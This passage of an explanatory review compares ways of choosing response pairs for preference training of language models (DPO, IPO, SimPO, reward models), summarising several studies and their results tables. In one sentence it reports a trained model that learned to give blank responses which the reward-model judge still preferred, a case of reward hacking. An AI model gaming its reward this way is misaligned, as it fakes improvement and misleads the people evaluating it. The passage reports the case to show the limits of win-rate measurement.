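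Melikidze and colleagues then used each set of pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. They tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general response quality, each scored from 0 to 1. The model's average score before training was 0.506. They also trained a separate reward model on each set and measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models pick the better response.

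| Rule | Judge's score, preferred response | Judge's score, other response | Average gain with DPO | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
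| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

With DPO, all three duelling bandit rules did worse than random pairs, while the two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, gained more than twice as much as random pairs. The four rules whose pairs differed by more than 1.5 points on the judge's scale each gained at least 0.11, and the others each gained less than 0.05. DRTS and DeltaUCB both produced a better model with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000.

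The size of this advantage depends partly on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares the model's responses with those of another model. Gains on it were much larger than on the other three benchmarks. Without it, the order stays the same, with average gains of 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random pairs. Repeating the experiments for the two new rules with five random seeds gave lower overall gains of 0.114 and 0.101. On three other collections of prompts, their gains were between 0.088 and 0.114, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random pairs.

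The reward-model results are less clear. InfoMax scored 0.019 higher than random pairs, just below the 0.02 difference that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant. The two new rules scored higher still in the main test, but over five seeds they averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random pairs. DeltaQwen did far worse than any other rule. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its pairs, which all came from the same two models.

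### The training method matters too

Melikidze and colleagues also used the same pairs with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. IPO optimizes for a high win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO adjusts the implicit reward for response length.

| Rule | Average gain, DPO | Average gain, IPO | Average gain, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
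| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |

Random pairs were much more competitive here. They did about as well as DeltaUCB with IPO, and with SimPO they were only 0.015 behind DRTS, which is about as much as SimPO's results vary between seeds. Random pairs with SimPO also beat every selection rule with DPO, so a developer using DPO with random pairs could gain more by changing the training method than by choosing pairs more carefully. However, DRTS and DeltaUCB needed fewer comparisons than random selection to get close to their final scores.

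InfoMax with IPO ruined the model, whose mathematics score fell from 0.758 to almost zero. Double Thompson Sampling, which pairs two strong responses, did as well as random selection with IPO, so such pairs can be useful. MaxMinLCB, which selected similar pairs, barely improved the model with any of the three training methods.

### When a model supplies its own responses

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection over random selection. The study used online DPO, in which the model being trained writes both responses, so the choice of pairs keeps changing as it learns. It tested one active rule, Muldrew's, which picks prompts to which the model's responses are unpredictable, then the response pairs with the widest gaps in implicit reward. The experiments trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful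 or good at following instructions. Three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5 judged the responses.

Each trained model's responses were compared with those of the same model before DPO. Random pairs led to the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of model, task and annotator, and the active rule did in the other 10. With GPT-5 as annotator and judge, the largest model won 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively chosen ones. A full cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 9 seconds with random pairs and 181 seconds with the active rule.

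A high win rate did not always mean a good model. In one run, Gemma 2B learned to give empty responses. By step 500 all 16 sampled responses were blank, yet the reward model serving as judge preferred them to the original model's responses more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In seven of the 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 percentage points under at least one method:

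| Model | Task | Annotator | Change with random pairs | Change with chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Harmlessness | Beaver | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2B | Harmlessness | DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmlessness | DeBERTa | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instructions | Skywork | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instructions | DeBERTa | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Gemma 2B | Instructions | Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |
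| Qwen3 1.7B | Instructions | Skywork | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might protect fragile models, based mainly on Gemma's harmlessness results. But it did not protect Gemma in instruction training, and in one case training collapsed only under the active rule. Each figure is an average over three seeds, so one failed run can account for most of it.

### Why the two studies disagree

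Both studies tested rules that favour wide gaps, but applied them to very different sets of responses. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a response from one of the largest open models with a response from a model a thousand times smaller. Two responses from the same model are usually much closer in quality, so even the widest gap may be small.

One of Melikidze's tests supports this explanation. The researchers ran DRTS again with different sets of models supplying the responses:

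| Models supplying responses | Average gain with DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| The 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |
| The 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| The 15 largest | 0.017 |

With only strong models, a rule for choosing pairs with wide gaps did no better than the duelling bandit rules did with all 30 models, and it gained less than random pairs drawn from the full set did. A developer who wants wide gaps therefore needs some poor responses, but can get most of the benefit from ten models.

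The two studies also measured the gap differently, which may have mattered. The average push from a pair is $p - q$, the difference between the annotator's preference and the model's current prediction. DRTS and DeltaUCB estimate the annotator's preference with a separate reward model, so they find pairs with a large $p - \tfrac12$. This is the whole push at the start of training, when $q = \tfrac12$. Muldrew's rule uses the implicit reward of the model being trained, so it finds pairs where $q$ is far from $\tfrac12$. If the annotator agrees with the model on such a pair, there is little left to learn. Neither study varied the measure of the gap while keeping the same responses, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

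Another reason is that random pairs are a stronger baseline when the model writes its own responses, because the pairs always reflect what it currently does, including its mistakes. Random clips from a learning agent had the same advantage in the experiments Christiano's group ran, where they worked as well as chosen ones.

The calculation also helps explain why rules that keep regret low work badly for DPO. These rules find good responses, but they pair two that are almost equally good. If annotators are split over such a pair, their labels push the model in opposite directions and cancel out. Melikidze's judge always gives the same answer to the same pair, so its labels don't cancel. But its choice between responses that score 4.9 and 4.7 may depend on details that differ from prompt to prompt, which would leave the model with no clear pattern to learn.

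Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, applied a similar idea to prompts. They sample several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the probability that each response beats each of the others, and compute the variance of these probabilities. Their mean is always one half, so the variance is the average squared gap between each probability and one half. They proved that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance, so the model can learn almost nothing from a prompt whose responses are all equally good. High variance does not guarantee a large gradient, because the bound is only an upper limit.

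In their tests, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance produced better models than training on a random half in all four combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was modest, between 0.2 and 3.4 percentage points in win rate after adjusting for length. Choosing prompts by variance also beat choosing them by the largest reward difference between any two responses, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The variance takes every pair of responses into account. If one of five responses is terrible and the other four are equally good, the largest difference is very large but the variance is only 0.10, out of a maximum of 0.25.

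In another experiment, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% from training on the full dataset. The labels came from UltraFeedback, which uses AI feedback, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human.

### Near-ties or wide gaps?

Zhao and Jun recommend nearly the opposite of what DRTS does. They want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, so their rules mostly select pairs whose order is still uncertain, which are often near-ties.

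DPO uses the same answers differently, to give the model one response to imitate and one to avoid. This signal is clearest when the two responses differ widely in quality, but the annotator's answer may then be so predictable that it contains almost no information. DeltaQwen, the extreme case, collects no annotator answers, yet it had the highest gain with DPO in the main comparison. This suggests that much of the benefit of wide quality gaps comes from showing the model clearly good and clearly bad responses, rather than from discovering what people prefer.

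A developer who wants to learn an unfamiliar preference, such as how cautious a medical assistant should be, cannot assume that a larger model's response is better. The learner then needs to ask questions whose answers are uncertain, as in preference elicitation. But uncertainty alone does not make a pair useful. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB selected close pairs and did worse than random selection, even at training reward models. Both compare only the strongest responses, so the reward model is trained on few bad ones. Zhao and Jun's rule, by contrast, chooses from all the pairs in a dataset.

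In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) adapted duelling Thompson sampling from Bayesian optimisation to train reward models. They applied the Laplace approximation only to the reward network's last layer, about 512 weights, to avoid the heavy computation of a Gaussian process. They also changed the rule for picking the second response, which now combines a score for how strong the response is with a score for how uncertain its chance of beating the first is. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight on strength, and the response with the highest combined score is chosen.

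Cercola and colleagues tested this on Pythia 70M, a very small language model, with another reward model as the annotator. After 1,400 comparisons, the best version predicted 59.7% of preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from one run each. The best $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the first test and 1 in the second. Picking the best of five settings after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage, but all five beat random pairs in both tests. They did not test whether the better reward models led to better language models.

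### Human annotators and larger models

AI judges or reward models supplied the answers in all the DPO experiments above. This makes large comparisons affordable, but the answers may differ from those people would give. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the same 50 pairs twice, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, compared with only about 60% for GPT-3.5. Even a consistent judge can disagree with people, and Melikidze's judge agreed with human annotators on 62.7% of comparisons in one test.

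Wide gaps may also help with human annotators, who make fewer mistakes on easy comparisons. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat random selection on people's answers in Anthropic's dataset. But people had given those answers in advance, and the test did not involve training a language model.

The models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for models with 70 billion or more, which might benefit even less from selection because they have already learned more before preference training. The test with the 15 largest models also suggests less benefit from rules that select for wide gaps between responses, because such gaps become rarer as a model's own responses become uniformly good, unless someone adds weaker responses on purpose.

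The amount of compute that selection requires also depends on where the responses come from. In Melikidze's system, generating the responses took 600 hours of GPU time, having the judge score them all took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. In normal use, the judge would score only the selected pairs, but the system would still need 30 responses per prompt, while random selection needs two. Generating the extra responses is worthwhile if each comparison takes an hour of a doctor's time, but harder to justify if an AI judge can make it for a fraction of a penny.
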